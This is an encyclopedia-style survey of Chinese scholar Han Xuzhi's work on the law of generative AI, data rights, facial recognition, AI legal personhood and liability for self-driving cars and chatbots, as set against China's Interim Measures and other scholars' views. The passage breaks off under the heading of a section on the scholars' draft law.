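# Han Xuzhi on the Legal Regulation of Generative AI in China

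## Han Xuzhi's career, earlier work on data, and the rules on generative AI

Han Xuzhi (韩旭至) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes about data, personal information and artificial intelligence. Han's recent work concerns generative AI, which produces new text, pictures, sound or video, and two older questions that it has made urgent: whether the law could treat a machine as a person, and who is liable when a machine does harm. In 2024 Han helped to write a model statute covering AI as a whole. Chinese regulators have so far preferred to regulate one technology at a time, but a number of Chinese scholars think this is no longer enough.

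The model statute is also the most reliable record of Han's career. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), subtitled a draft for suggestions from scholars and called the scholars' draft here, appeared on 16 March 2024 on the WeChat account of a digital-law institute at East China University of Political Science and Law. It lists Han, then an associate professor at that university, as one of seven drafters. Five of the others were also university academics: Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun, Zhao Jingwu, Zheng Zhifeng and Xu Xiaoben. Cheng Ying was a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The draft never became law, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, records it only as a proposal. Reports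 that Han later moved to Huazhong University of Science and Technology are unconfirmed, so the position held in March 2024 is the last one known for certain.

Han's research topics have followed those of the field. In *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, a survey of Chinese research on digital law between 2018 and 2023, Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024) describe a first wave of work on "smart courts" and a second on privacy, platforms and algorithms. The second wave grew up around the drafting of the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which has been in force since November 2021. Song and Zhao also report a complaint that the field neglects basic legal theory and produces work of little substance. Han's earlier writing belongs mostly to the second wave and deals with fairly basic questions.

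### Personal information and the ownership of data

Generative models learn from large amounts of text and images, much of it about real people and much of it stored on companies' servers. What a developer may lawfully train on therefore depends on what counts as personal information and whether anyone can own data. Han studied both questions before chatbots made them urgent.

Han's book *个人信息的法律界定及类型化研究* (roughly, *The Legal Definition and Classification of Personal Information*) addresses how to define personal information. Article 4 of the PIPL covers information "related to" an identified or identifiable person, excluding anonymised information. This is a broad definition, since almost any fact relates to somebody. Cheng Xiao (2024), in *个人信息范围的界定与要件判断*, traces how the statutory concept widened between the Cybersecurity Law and the PIPL, and proposes narrowing it by requiring information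 both to relate to a person and to make that person identifiable, where a looser reading would accept either. Cheng would also ask whether the information has some causal link to the person's interests, and would limit whose ability to identify the person counts and by what means. For example, a sentence on a web forum about an unnamed tenant who owes rent relates to someone, but on Cheng's reading it is personal information only if the relevant people could realistically work out who the tenant is. For a developer scraping millions of forums, whether both conditions are required determines how much of the data needs a legal basis under the PIPL.

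On ownership, Han published *数据确权的困境及破解之道* (*The Difficulty of Assigning Rights in Data and the Way Out*) in the journal *Oriental Law* (东方法学) in 2020. Zhou Hanhua's *数据确权的误区* (2023), a long attack on data ownership in the journal *Legal Research* (法学研究), refers readers to Han's article for a full survey of the new theories of data rights. Zhou names several scholars who want property rights in data and several who object, and cites Han separately from both groups. That footnote is good evidence that Han knew the debate well, but it doesn't show which solution Han preferred.

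The debate is based on a distinction that the American scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. A property rule requires anyone who wants to take a thing to agree a price with its owner first, while a liability rule lets them take it and pay an objectively fixed sum afterwards. Property rules suit things with clear boundaries and few parties, because bargaining is easier. Zhou gives the example of Chinese farmland. After 2011, the state registered each household's plot, including its boundaries and lease, and farmers could then trade their rights more easily.

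Zhou argues that data has no such boundaries. A patient does not possess the health records that a hospital keeps. A platform holds pages that users wrote, profiles that it generated itself and machine logs, and other firms continuously draw on the same material through software interfaces. A self-driving car produces one to five terabytes of data an hour but still needs other people's data to drive safely. Nobody can bargain in advance over such a flow, so the law can only compensate for misuse afterwards, whether or not a statute calls the data property.

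Chinese courts already do much of this. When the networking app Maimai took data from the microblogging site Weibo, the court required consent from Maimai's own users, from Weibo and from Weibo's users. In a case between the review site Dianping and the search company Baidu, the court held that the reviews were the product of Dianping's labour but that this gave Dianping no statutory right. It still held that copying them was unfair competition. Zhou cites figures from Zhejiang province, where courts closed 14 such civil cases between 2016 and mid-2021. They found unfair competition in nine of the ten that ended in a judgment.

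Zhou also argues that ownership of data would do damage. Most Chinese proposals split the rights in each piece of data among the person it describes, the firm that collected it and sometimes others. Each holder could then block the others from using it. The property scholar Michael Heller named this problem the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource is underused because it has too many owners. The European Commission considered a "data producer's right" in 2017 and dropped it after broad opposition, including from industry. Its 2022 proposal for a Data Act instead imposed duties on data holders to share data.

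In *数据何以确权*, Wang Liming (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion. Wang finds that unfair-competition law, intellectual property law and the PIPL leave gaps even when combined, and that clear rights would reward the work of producing data and help it circulate. Under Wang's two-layer scheme, the people and firms that data comes from keep their prior interests, while the processor gains a property right to hold, use, profit from and dispose of the data, and a claim to stop interference.

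The Zhejiang judgments weaken Wang's premise that firms lack protection, but there are only ten of them, and they show only that victims can win. Rulings against copycats give only indirect guidance to a firm that wants to license a dataset and needs to know what it can sell. There is also some tension between Zhou's claim that data can bear only a liability rule and Zhou's claim that existing criminal law and consent rules protect data as strongly as a property rule would. Neither point defeats Zhou's anticommons argument, which applies most strongly to the material that generative AI uses, because bargaining with every holder of a partial right is especially impractical when a training set draws on millions of sources.

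Han's article *认真对待数字社会的个人拒绝权* (*Taking Seriously the Individual's Right to Refuse in Digital Society*) deals with the other side of consent, the power to say no. Article 24 of the PIPL already lets a person reject a decision made by a machine alone if it has a major effect on their interests. Wang Yuan's *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径* (2022) compares this with European law, which generally prohibits such decisions and then allows exceptions. Wang Yuan argues that the European "human in the loop" is best understood as a duty on whoever runs the system to intervene, not as a right of the person affected. The difference matters because a right to refuse protects only those who know about the decision and object. The clearest text on refusal that bears Han's name is Article 35 of the jointly written scholars' draft, which would let users decline AI altogether, except where it is part of a product's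 basic functions, and demand that a human take part in redoing a decision.

### Facial recognition: identifying and analysing

Han extended the concern with personal data to facial recognition in *刷脸的法律治理：由身份识别到识别分析* (*The Legal Governance of Face Scanning: From Identification to Analysis*), published in 2021. The article distinguishes identifying a person from analysing the person identified. For example, a gate identifies a traveller by matching their face to a passport photograph. A shop camera that recognises a returning customer and then estimates their mood or income is also analysing the customer, who may never learn of it.

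Other scholars emphasize different issues. Hu Ling (2021), in *刷脸*, treats face scanning as an identity system, a key to an account in cyberspace, and sees part of the danger in the automatic pooling of personal information behind the scan. This concern is close to Han's worry about analysis. Huang Yinxu (2025), in *端侧人工智能时代的人脸识别技术治理转型*, is more optimistic about identification and argues that the law should treat facial recognition as digital infrastructure linking physical and online identity, subject to tests of necessity and context.

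Chinese rules have been inconsistent about the distinction that Han drew. Zhong Lun's *Analysis of Regulatory Requirements and Key Points of Compliance in Face Recognition* summarises a draft national standard of April 2021 that divided the processing of face images into verification, identification and face analysis. Face analysis covers tasks such as counting a crowd, which do not involve establishing who anyone is. In July of that year the Supreme People's Court issued 16 articles on civil cases about facial recognition, which China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues New Rules for Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) describes as covering scope, tort and contract. The court's list of infringing conduct includes all three kinds of processing.

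The main regulation on facial recognition, the Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology, is narrower than its 2023 draft. According to Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?*, the authorities cut several detailed provisions before issuing it in March 2025, with effect from 1 June. The draft would have barred using the technology to analyse a person's race, religion, health or social class, with exceptions such as consent and public security. The final text has no such article. It defines the technology by its ability to identify individuals, which Baker McKenzie finds typically covers checking one face against one stored record and searching for one face among many.

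Within that scope, an organisation must by default store face data locally and carry out an impact assessment beforehand, keeping the records for at least three years, as China Development Brief's *Security Management Measures Concerning the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* explains. China Law Library also points to limits on making a face scan the only way to verify identity. These rules protect people well at the moment of recognition but add little about what a system infers next. Han singled out that later stage, and the PIPL's general rules on sensitive information have to cover it. A camera that guesses shoppers' ages without matching their faces to anyone seems to fall outside the 2025 Measures.

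### The Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI for comment on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. On 13 July, it and six other agencies published the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which took effect on 15 August.

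The April draft was much stricter than the final version. It required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard that no language model could meet, and it made providers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider had three months to retrain it to keep the content from recurring. Users had to give their real identities. Providers who broke the rules could be fined up to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty.

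The July text turned most of these guarantees into duties of effort, requiring providers to take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable and to improve the quality of training data. It also dropped the three-month deadline, the real-name rule and the separate fines, and penalties now come mainly from existing statutes such as the PIPL. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) sees China's approach to AI regulation in general as strategically lenient. She argues that it may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, at the risk that rules lag behind the technology until an accident happens. The changes between April and July fit that description, although some of them only removed demands that nobody could have satisfied.

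The Interim Measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that other firms build on. They do not cover a company or university that develops a model but does not offer it to the public. Responsibility therefore falls more on the provider of the service than on the model's developer or the user. One firm is often both developer and provider, so the difference between the two roles is easy to miss until something goes wrong.

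When training a model, a provider must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The Interim Measures thus rely on existing rights and do not settle the dispute between Zhou and Wang Liming over who owns data. Once the service is running, the provider is responsible for its output as a producer of online content. It must keep out content that the state prohibits, such as incitement to subvert state power, and act against discrimination. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also protect what users type in, label synthetic images and video, take steps to keep minors from relying on the service too heavily, and handle complaints. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people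 also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

The rules on generative AI operate alongside other laws. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL among the binding rules, along with separate provisions on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for deepfakes and similar content. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) adds that tort, consumer, competition and criminal law apply to AI where relevant.

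Since then the regulator has continued to write rules one topic at a time. Rules in force since 1 September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry visible labels and hidden markers in its file data. In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services such as companion chatbots. China still has no general AI law. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that no official draft has followed.

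## Governing generative AI through the human–machine relationship

The Interim Measures start from the provider of a service. Han's 2023 article, *生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与路径优化——以人机关系为视角* (roughly, *Updating the Logic and Improving the Path of Generative AI Governance, from the Perspective of the Human–Machine Relationship*), starts instead from the division of roles and control between people and an AI system. It reportedly appeared in the administrative-law journal *行政法学研究*. The title establishes this starting point, but not Han's reasons for choosing it or Han's verdict on particular provisions of the Interim Measures. Other Chinese scholars have written about the same relationship and rules, but their arguments are not evidence of Han's.

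China's earlier rules on algorithms assumed a fairly passive user. Zou and Zhang (2025) explain in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the provisions on recommendation algorithms let people turn recommendations off, delete the tags a platform has attached to them, and get an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests. Those rights suit a news feed, which picks from existing items while the user scrolls, but a chatbot user writes the request, argues with the answer and decides what to do with it. The right to turn the system off is of little use to someone who wants the answer and needs to know how far to trust it.

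Yan Lulu, Cheng Cong and Guo Changwei (2026), in *生成式人工智能主体性的矛盾张力与治理研究*, describe a set of tensions in generative AI. More interactive systems are less transparent, more autonomous ones are harder to control, and creative output makes it unclear who is responsible. They propose explainable AI and expert intermediaries to restore transparency, user participation in design and feedback to restore control, and shared responsibility for what the system produces. Shared responsibility is the weakest of these proposals as a legal rule because it does not specify how much each party bears.

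Scholars who start from the human–machine relationship can also have different aims for it. *从规制到治理* (*From Regulation to Governance*, 2024) puts people at the centre and seeks cooperation that benefits both humans and machines, supported by tiered governance, review by several bodies and incentives for firms that comply. Tan Zuocai is warier in *ChatGPT的法律风险与治理路径* (2023), listing excessive trust in algorithms among the causes of harm and proposing a principle of limited trust, alongside the defence of human dignity. A designer who wanted limited trust would add interruptions to the conversation that one who wanted smooth cooperation would remove. Regulators who focus on the relationship therefore still have to decide what the rules should be.

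### A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice

Suppose a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin asks a health app's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The chatbot says yes, even though the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. One company runs the app and another built the underlying model.

The company that runs the app is the provider. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires it only to make an effort to ensure that output is accurate, so a single wrong answer does not prove a breach. The regulator would have to look at what the company did beforehand, for example whether it tested the chatbot on common drug interactions. Article 10, which bears more directly on the human–machine relationship, requires the provider to publish which people, occasions and purposes the service is for, and to guide users towards a rational understanding of the technology. A notice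 that the chatbot is unsuitable for decisions about medication would help to meet that duty, but it would seem inconsistent with advertising the app for health advice.

Once the provider learns of the answer, it may have a duty under Article 14 to deal with it as illegal content. Article 4 prohibits "false and harmful information", which arguably covers dangerous medical advice, but the wording fits a rumour better than an apparently honest mistake in a private conversation.

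A developer that sells access to its model through a programming interface also counts as a provider, while one that only publishes the model for others to download probably falls outside the Interim Measures. The regulator narrowed the scope deliberately. Zou and Zhang note that the April 2023 draft was not limited to public-facing services, and that the limit appeared in the final version after companies, academics and others had commented. The patient has no duty to check the answer and can complain to the provider.

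Tan would change this allocation by giving developers and designers the main burden of compliance and by varying the duty to disclose a system's limits with the user's expertise. A pharmacist who uses the chatbot as a reminder plausibly needs less warning than the patient does, but the chatbot usually doesn't know which of them is typing. It could ask, but people can lie, and it could infer the answer from their messages only by analysing more of their personal information. A provider could avoid the problem by writing every medical answer for a layperson, though this would make the answers somewhat less useful to professionals.

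### Whether the rules fit large models

Qin Ruibiao, of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, thinks the problem with the Interim Measures goes beyond any one article. *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* (2024) shares the phrase "updating the logic" with Han's title, but its abstract starts from the technology. Large models are general-purpose and show "emergence", meaning that they gain abilities nobody designed as they grow. They have also changed the industry, in which one firm now builds a large model and others rent it as a service or turn it into specific applications. Qin argues that the Interim Measures rest on three strategies from an earlier period of AI, namely sorting systems by risk, holding platforms responsible and making algorithms transparent.

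The warfarin case shows why each strategy might fall short. A model that answers questions about drugs may also write poems and computer code, so it has no single level of risk. Articles 3 and 16 of the Interim Measures call for tiered supervision but leave the tiers to later rules. Platform responsibility falls on the app company, which may be unable to retrain a model that it only rents. For transparency, Article 19 lets regulators demand an account of the training data and of how the algorithm works, but a developer could comply fully and still be unable to explain why the model generated an answer approving the ibuprofen.

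Qin proposes remedies within the existing framework. Layered governance would set different rules for different levels of the industry, such as the underlying model and the final application, and agile governance would let regulators revise the rules as the technology changes. Qin would also extend duties to more of the firms in the chain and use ethical governance to make up for the limits of transparency and explanation.

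The case for extending duties along the chain is strong, because the firm best able to fix an error is often not the one the user deals with. The charge of rigidity is less convincing. The regulator finished the Interim Measures quickly, and Zou and Zhang point out that Chinese lawmakers often use "interim" rules to test an approach before writing a higher-level law. In February 2024, a national standards committee added detailed security requirements for training data, the model itself and the provider's safety measures. These bring regulation closer to the model, although they still bind the service provider. Ethical governance seems a poor substitute for explanation, because an ethics committee might persuade a company to test its chatbot more carefully but would not tell the patient what went wrong.

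A regulator following Qin's approach would look for different evidence than one focusing on the human–machine relationship. Qin's layers follow the supply of the technology from firm to firm, but a regulator who wanted to learn whether patients believe a chatbot too readily would have to study the patients.

### Training data and continuous checking

*论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* (*Legal Risks and Governance Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence*), an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, also accepts the Interim Measures as a basic framework but criticizes some of their provisions. Its abstract distinguishes risks in training from risks in generation. In training, a developer may infringe copyright or misuse personal information. The risks in generation include false statements, bias, loss of control over abilities that emerge unexpectedly, and misuse of algorithms in human–machine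 interaction.

The article argues that a model's performance depends on the size and quality of its training data, so the law should widen the reasonable use of copyrighted works and personal data that are already public. This fits a common view in Chinese policy. Zou and Zhang cite Wang Liming, the advocate of property rights in data, as arguing that China's greatest danger is falling behind technologically. Wang's two positions are compatible only if clear rights make data easier to buy. If those rights instead produce the deadlock that Zhou Hanhua fears, they would slow the developers Wang wants to help.

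More data would not necessarily have helped the warfarin patient. Public forums contain plenty of bad medical advice, and a developer improves a medical chatbot more by adding reliable sources than by adding forum posts. People who describe their illnesses online also have an interest in how those descriptions are used. The PIPL already allows organisations to process public personal information within a reasonable scope unless the person expressly refuses. An operator can easily honour a refusal by deleting a row from a database, but doing so is much harder once a model has learned from the text. A wider exception for training would therefore weaken the right to refuse, which Han has written about separately.

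The article also proposes assessing output continuously, through a feedback system based on the idea behind "constitutional AI", a method the American company Anthropic introduced in 2022. In this method, developers write a set of principles, and a model criticises and revises its own answers in light of them. The developers then train the model on the results.

Article 14 already provides for part of continuous assessment, because it links the removal of bad content to correction of the model. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (2024) takes the article as a sign that oversight must adapt as generative AI changes. Continuous assessment would go further by looking for errors before anyone complained. This would help the patient, who may never discover that the advice was wrong. But a model that lacks information about the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen can review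 its answer against a principle of honesty and find no error. Medical checking needs an outside source, such as a drug database or a pharmacist who samples the answers.

The choice of principles also matters, because the method can be used with principles that protect either the user or the state. The Interim Measures require content to uphold "core socialist values", and a provider could use the same method to remove political speech more thoroughly.

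### Companion chatbots and agents

Chinese regulators have since begun to regulate the human–machine relationship itself. They issued draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, adopted them on 10 April 2026 and brought them into force on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance*. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, providers must continuously display a label telling users that the service is AI and has no human emotions or consciousness, and they may not train models on users' interactions or sensitive personal information.

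The label is a version of limited trust, aimed at people who might mistake a companion chatbot for a friend. It corrects a false belief about what the machine is, but does less for users who know they are talking to software and depend on it anyway, or for a patient who trusts a chatbot because it seems more knowledgeable than a person. The training ban goes against the Beijing article's general preference for more data, although that article concerns public material and the ban protects private conversations.

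Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, further change the division of control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores how far the Chinese regime reaches each part of an AI system, giving it 3 each for source data, the model and output, but 0 for agents. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, as revised in September 2025, lists agents among the risks, but regulators had not yet produced an instrument for them. An agent that made the same mistake about warfarin could order the ibuprofen itself before the patient had a chance to ask a pharmacist.

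## Legal personhood and liability for harm caused by AI

When an AI system harms someone, a court has to decide who pays. The usual candidates are the developer, the provider and the user, but since about 2017 some Chinese scholars have wanted to add the system itself. The system would then need legal personhood, meaning it could hold rights and duties in its own name, as people and companies do. Judging by its title, Han's *人工智能法律主体批判* (*A Critique of AI as a Legal Subject*), which reportedly appeared in Anhui University's journal in 2019, criticizes this idea. The title does not include Han's reasons, but other scholars have argued against personhood in some detail.

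### The dispute over personhood

Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024), in *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定*, argue that AI has no will of its own and no property from which to pay damages, and that it lacks individuality because anyone can copy it. If a court ordered a chatbot to compensate a patient, for example, its operator could delete the indebted copy and start an identical one. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, object to AI personhood on philosophical grounds. They trace the history of the concepts of "subject" and "person" and conclude that only humans have dignity and can bear moral and legal responsibility.

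Shi Guanbin (2019), a civil-law scholar at Hainan University, answers objections of this kind in *人工智能民事主体资格论*. Shi argues that neither biology nor intelligence can be a condition of personhood, because companies are legal persons without having bodies or feelings, and infants are legal persons although they can hardly reason. Some opponents cite Kant's principle that people are ends and not mere tools, and fear that personhood for machines would degrade humans. Shi replies that companies have long been persons while remaining instruments for making their owners money, so a robot could also be a person in law and still belong to someone.

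A company acts through its directors and staff, and the law treats their decisions as the company's own. The comparison between companies and AI is weak on this point, because nobody inside a self-driving car makes decisions in that way. Shi answers that a program's calculations derive from the will of the humans who created it. If so, that is also a reason to hold those humans liable for the harm it causes.

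Shi's more practical answer to the problem of property is compulsory liability insurance, which each robot would have when it left the factory. The insured sum would work like a company's registered capital. The owner would hold whatever the robot earned, but victims could claim those earnings once the insurance ran out. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If insurers refused, the robot would have to stop transacting, and an owner who let it continue would be jointly liable for all the consequences. Shi nevertheless sees no urgent need for any of this. Existing law can deal with car accidents and with copyright in machine-made works, so in Shi's view the choice depends on what best serves human interests.

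Sun Na (2024), in *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考*, goes further, arguing that generative AI already merits personhood. Sun's evidence includes its emergent ability to understand and the growth of models towards the scale of the human brain, although a model's size seems a poor reason to make it liable for damages. Sun would give an AI agent a guardian and treat it as a person of limited capacity, the Civil Code's category for older children and adults with impaired judgment. Guardians must pay for any harm that the ward's property does not cover, although a court can reduce the amount if the guardian supervised properly. Because a chatbot owns nothing, its guardian would pay almost all the damages. If the provider were the guardian, the result would be close to suing the provider directly, except that the provider could seek a reduction by showing that it had supervised the AI properly.

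Other supporters openly describe AI personhood as a legal fiction. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探*, an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, justifies the fiction by its benefits to people and proposes rules for creating, supervising and ending AI legal persons and for giving them property.

The two sides are therefore fairly close on money, because humans would fund the insurance or act as guardian in any case. They disagree about what personhood is. Shi and the fiction theorists regard it as a legal device that a legislature may use wherever it helps people, while Li and colleagues think it recognises something that only humans possess. More capable AI would not settle this disagreement, since it could still lack dignity in Li and colleagues' sense. Traffic accidents, however, are a good test of whether personhood would get victims paid more reliably.

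### Self-driving cars

*The Liability Structure of Automated Driving*, published in Shanghai University's social-science journal in March 2019, sets out a detailed alternative to personhood. The article is attributed to Han, but the attribution is unconfirmed because the journal's page gives only the author's institution, the law faculty of East China University of Political Science and Law. The article treats a self-driving car as a product and divides the cost of accidents among people and firms. It also calls for the Civil Code, which China was then drafting, to deal with self-driving cars.

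A firm that converts an ordinary car to drive itself counts as a producer under this scheme. It is strictly liable, meaning it must compensate for harm from a defect even if it was not at fault. A car is defective if it falls short of what a reasonable consumer would expect. A buyer can fairly expect a self-driving car to notice a cyclist at dusk, and a court can apply that standard without deciding how an engineer should have written the software.

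The scheme also presumes causation and reverses the burden of proof, so the producer would have to show, for example, that its software did not cause a crash. This makes sense because the producer usually controls the data and understands the system, while an injured cyclist does neither.

Finally, the article excludes the development-risk defence, which protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. China's Product Quality Law allows this defence. Excluding it matters a good deal for software that learns, because a producer could often argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular failure. Shi's survey records the opposing worry, that heavy product liability will discourage manufacturers from bringing self-driving cars to market. The worry is reasonable because, although producers can pass on much of the cost through prices and insurance,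 insurers find unknown defects hard to price.

The article then distinguishes two kinds of car. In a highly automated car, the producer and the user are jointly and severally liable for an accident, so the victim may claim the whole loss from either. In a driverless car, the producer alone is liable. Three layers of insurance support these rules:

| Layer | Who buys it |
|---|---|
| Compulsory traffic insurance | The car's owner or keeper |
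| Commercial motor insurance | The user or the producer |
| Product-liability insurance | The producer or the seller |

Suppose a car hits a cyclist, whose losses come to 1 million yuan (all figures here are invented). Compulsory insurance pays the first 200,000 yuan, leaving 800,000. If the car is highly automated, the cyclist can demand the whole 800,000 from its user. The user's commercial policy might pay 500,000 and the producer's product-liability insurer the other 300,000. The cyclist does not have to prove whether the user was slow to take the wheel or the software was slow to prompt the user to do so. If a court later holds the producer three-quarters responsible, the producer's share is 600,000 yuan, and the user's insurer can recover 300,000.

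If the car is driverless, the person inside is only a passenger and owes nothing. The owner's compulsory policy still pays 200,000 yuan. The producer owes the remaining 800,000 yuan, which its own insurance covers up to the policy limits.

Joint liability is hard on a user who did nothing wrong. Shi describes another scholar's proposal that would make the driver liable for ignoring a request to take over, and the manufacturer liable if the car never made one. This is fairer to both, but the cyclist could be left waiting for compensation while they argue over the car's records. On criminal law, Wei Chao (2024) argues in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* that users may rely on the car to obey traffic rules and should not face criminal liability when it fails to. This view can be consistent with joint liability for compensation, because punishment requires blame, whereas a user's insurer can pay even when the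 user is blameless.

An article in the preceding issue of the same Shanghai journal took the opposite approach. *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究*, published in January 2019 by an author at Shanghai University of International Business and Economics, proposed making the car itself a legal person. When a private car caused an accident, insurance would pay first. For damages above the policy limit, the police would assess the car's responsibility as the "driver", and the car would pay from its own property. It could then recover the money from its designer, manufacturer, seller or user. For cars in public use, the industry as a whole would pay through a fund. Shi seems to have missed this article, because Shi wrote that December that apparently no scholar wanted to solve the problem of self-driving accidents through personhood.

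Suppose insurance pays 700,000 yuan of the same cyclist's losses and the car owes the other 300,000. A family car has no income, so the cyclist's claim against it is worthless unless someone has given it money. Any claim the car has against its manufacturer is useful only if somebody pursues it. Under the scheme attributed to Han, the cyclist claims directly from the manufacturer.

Feng Jue, writing in the Japanese journal *比較法学*, opposes legal personhood for smart cars because they lack assets, and argues that its supporters must prove it is useful. Feng discusses Xu Zhongyuan's proposal that manufacturers, developers and drivers finance a fund to pay for the car's liabilities. This would solve the lack of assets, but the fund could pay victims just as well if the car were not a legal person.

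Shi's plan could also leave victims without full compensation. If they could be paid only from a robot's insurance and earnings, the robot's personhood would limit what its owner and manufacturer could lose, much as a company protects its shareholders. The cyclist would bear any loss those sources did not cover. A legislature could keep the manufacturer liable as well, but personhood would then add little.

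Wei reports that four Chinese ministries selected nine consortia in June 2024 to trial cars with higher levels of automation, and that companies already offered fully driverless rides in cities including Wuhan and Shenzhen. Zhang, Tie and Zhou (2025) also reject personhood and would rely on existing law together with compulsory insurance bought by producers. For driverless cars, this seems better than making the owner buy the compulsory layer, because the party that controls the risk would also pay the premium.

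### Liability for generated text and images

The scholars' draft is the clearest text on liability for generative AI that bears Han's name. Article 7 makes developers, providers and users bear the "corresponding" legal liability for their own activities, and the draft later specifies situations in which each is liable for misuse. Under Article 26, the state encourages developers and providers to buy suitable insurance, including third-party liability cover, and encourages insurers to design it. Zhang and colleagues' wording does not require insurance, so a patient who won a claim against an uninsured start-up could still go unpaid if the company went bankrupt.

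Under current law, Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content. Where personal information is involved, the provider also has the responsibilities of a personal-information handler. Article 9 also requires the provider to sign an agreement with registered users that sets out each side's rights and duties. "Producer" has a different meaning here from the one in product liability, and Article 9 does not make the provider strictly liable for every loss that its output causes. Nor can the provider use the service agreement as a defence against someone who never signed it, such as a person whom the chatbot has defamed.

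Victims therefore depend mainly on the Civil Code. *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (2025), by Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong of China University of Political Science and Law, discusses how the code applies. Under Article 1165, a user whose deepfake infringes someone's rights is liable if at fault. Providers can also be at fault, and Liu and Ma cite a case brought by the company Shanghai Xinchuanghua in which the Guangzhou Internet Court held a provider liable partly because it had failed to label generated content.

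The car article appeared more than three years before ChatGPT, and Han is not known to have proposed extending its scheme to text and images. The article's treatment of firms that convert cars would apply fairly well to generative AI. A company that turns a general model into a health app resembles one that turns an ordinary car into a self-driving one, since both create a new use with new dangers. In the earlier example of the patient on warfarin, the app company would therefore be a producer even though another firm built the model.

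Consumer expectations are a less reliable test for chatbots than for cars. Everyone expects a car not to hit cyclists, but expectations of a chatbot vary because people use the same one for fiction and for medical questions. A provider could also lower expectations by warning that any answer might be wrong. The test would work best for specialised products, such as an app advertised for health advice.

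Causation also differs, because a car injures a cyclist directly, while the chatbot's answer harms the patient only if the patient believes it and takes the ibuprofen. The provider can show from its logs what the chatbot wrote, but the patient knows better why they took the pill. A court could reasonably presume that a defect in the system produced the bad answer and still require the patient to show that they relied on the answer.

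Joint liability between producer and user makes little sense when the user is the victim, as in the warfarin case. It makes more sense when a user publishes a fake image of someone else. Even then, making the provider pay for the whole loss would be harsh if the user deliberately evaded its safeguards.

Compulsory insurance would also be harder to arrange for chatbots than for cars. Cars have registered owners, and insurers have long records of accidents. A chatbot's mistakes range from a wrong dose to a false accusation, and a single fault in a model can affect millions of conversations. Product-liability insurance for specialised uses such as medicine seems more feasible than a policy for every chatbot user.

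Strict liability is the most doubtful part to transfer. The Product Quality Law covers goods processed or manufactured for sale, and a conversation with a chatbot looks more like a service. There is also a policy reason for caution, because a provider that had to pay for every harmful error might refuse to answer any medical questions, even those it would have answered correctly.

Liu and Ma move some of the responsibility to users. They argue that regulators have concentrated on providers, although users choose what to request and publish. They rely on a German doctrine that requires people to take reasonable care that their activities do not endanger others. In one of the cases behind the doctrine, a vet called to an emergency slaughter failed to protect a butcher with a wounded hand from a cow's anthrax. As a professional, the vet could foresee and prevent the danger. Liu and Ma accept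 that ordinary users have less control than professionals, but would not exempt ordinary users, because they can easily make damaging deepfakes.

Under their proposal, everyone would have to label deepfakes conspicuously, and nobody could use AI to deceive people in ways that seriously harmed someone's rights. Before relying on output or passing it on, users would also have to check it as carefully as a reasonable person in their position would. This duty would cover obviously illegal, discriminatory or false content and risks that the provider had explained. It therefore depends on how well the provider explains what the service is for, as Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires.

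Liu and Ma go too far in making users ultimately responsible for infringing output in general. A person who publishes a fake photograph controls the last step before the harm, but someone who receives a convincing false answer may be unable to detect the error. The car scheme accounts for this difference better because users are no longer liable once they have no driving to do.

Their separate rules for professionals are more persuasive. A hospital that used a chatbot to advise patients would have many more duties than the patient asking about ibuprofen at home. It would have to assign trained staff to supervise the chatbot, control the quality of the data they entered and keep the chatbot's logs for at least six months. If the hospital found a danger, it would have to stop using the chatbot and notify the provider and the regulator.

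## A general AI law and the sorting of AI by risk

Courts apply liability rules after someone is harmed. The scholars' draft, a single statute of 96 articles covering all kinds of AI, also sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. Because the draft was written jointly, no article can be attributed to Han alone, but Han has separately defended its provisions on what the law covers and excludes.

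### How the scholars' draft works

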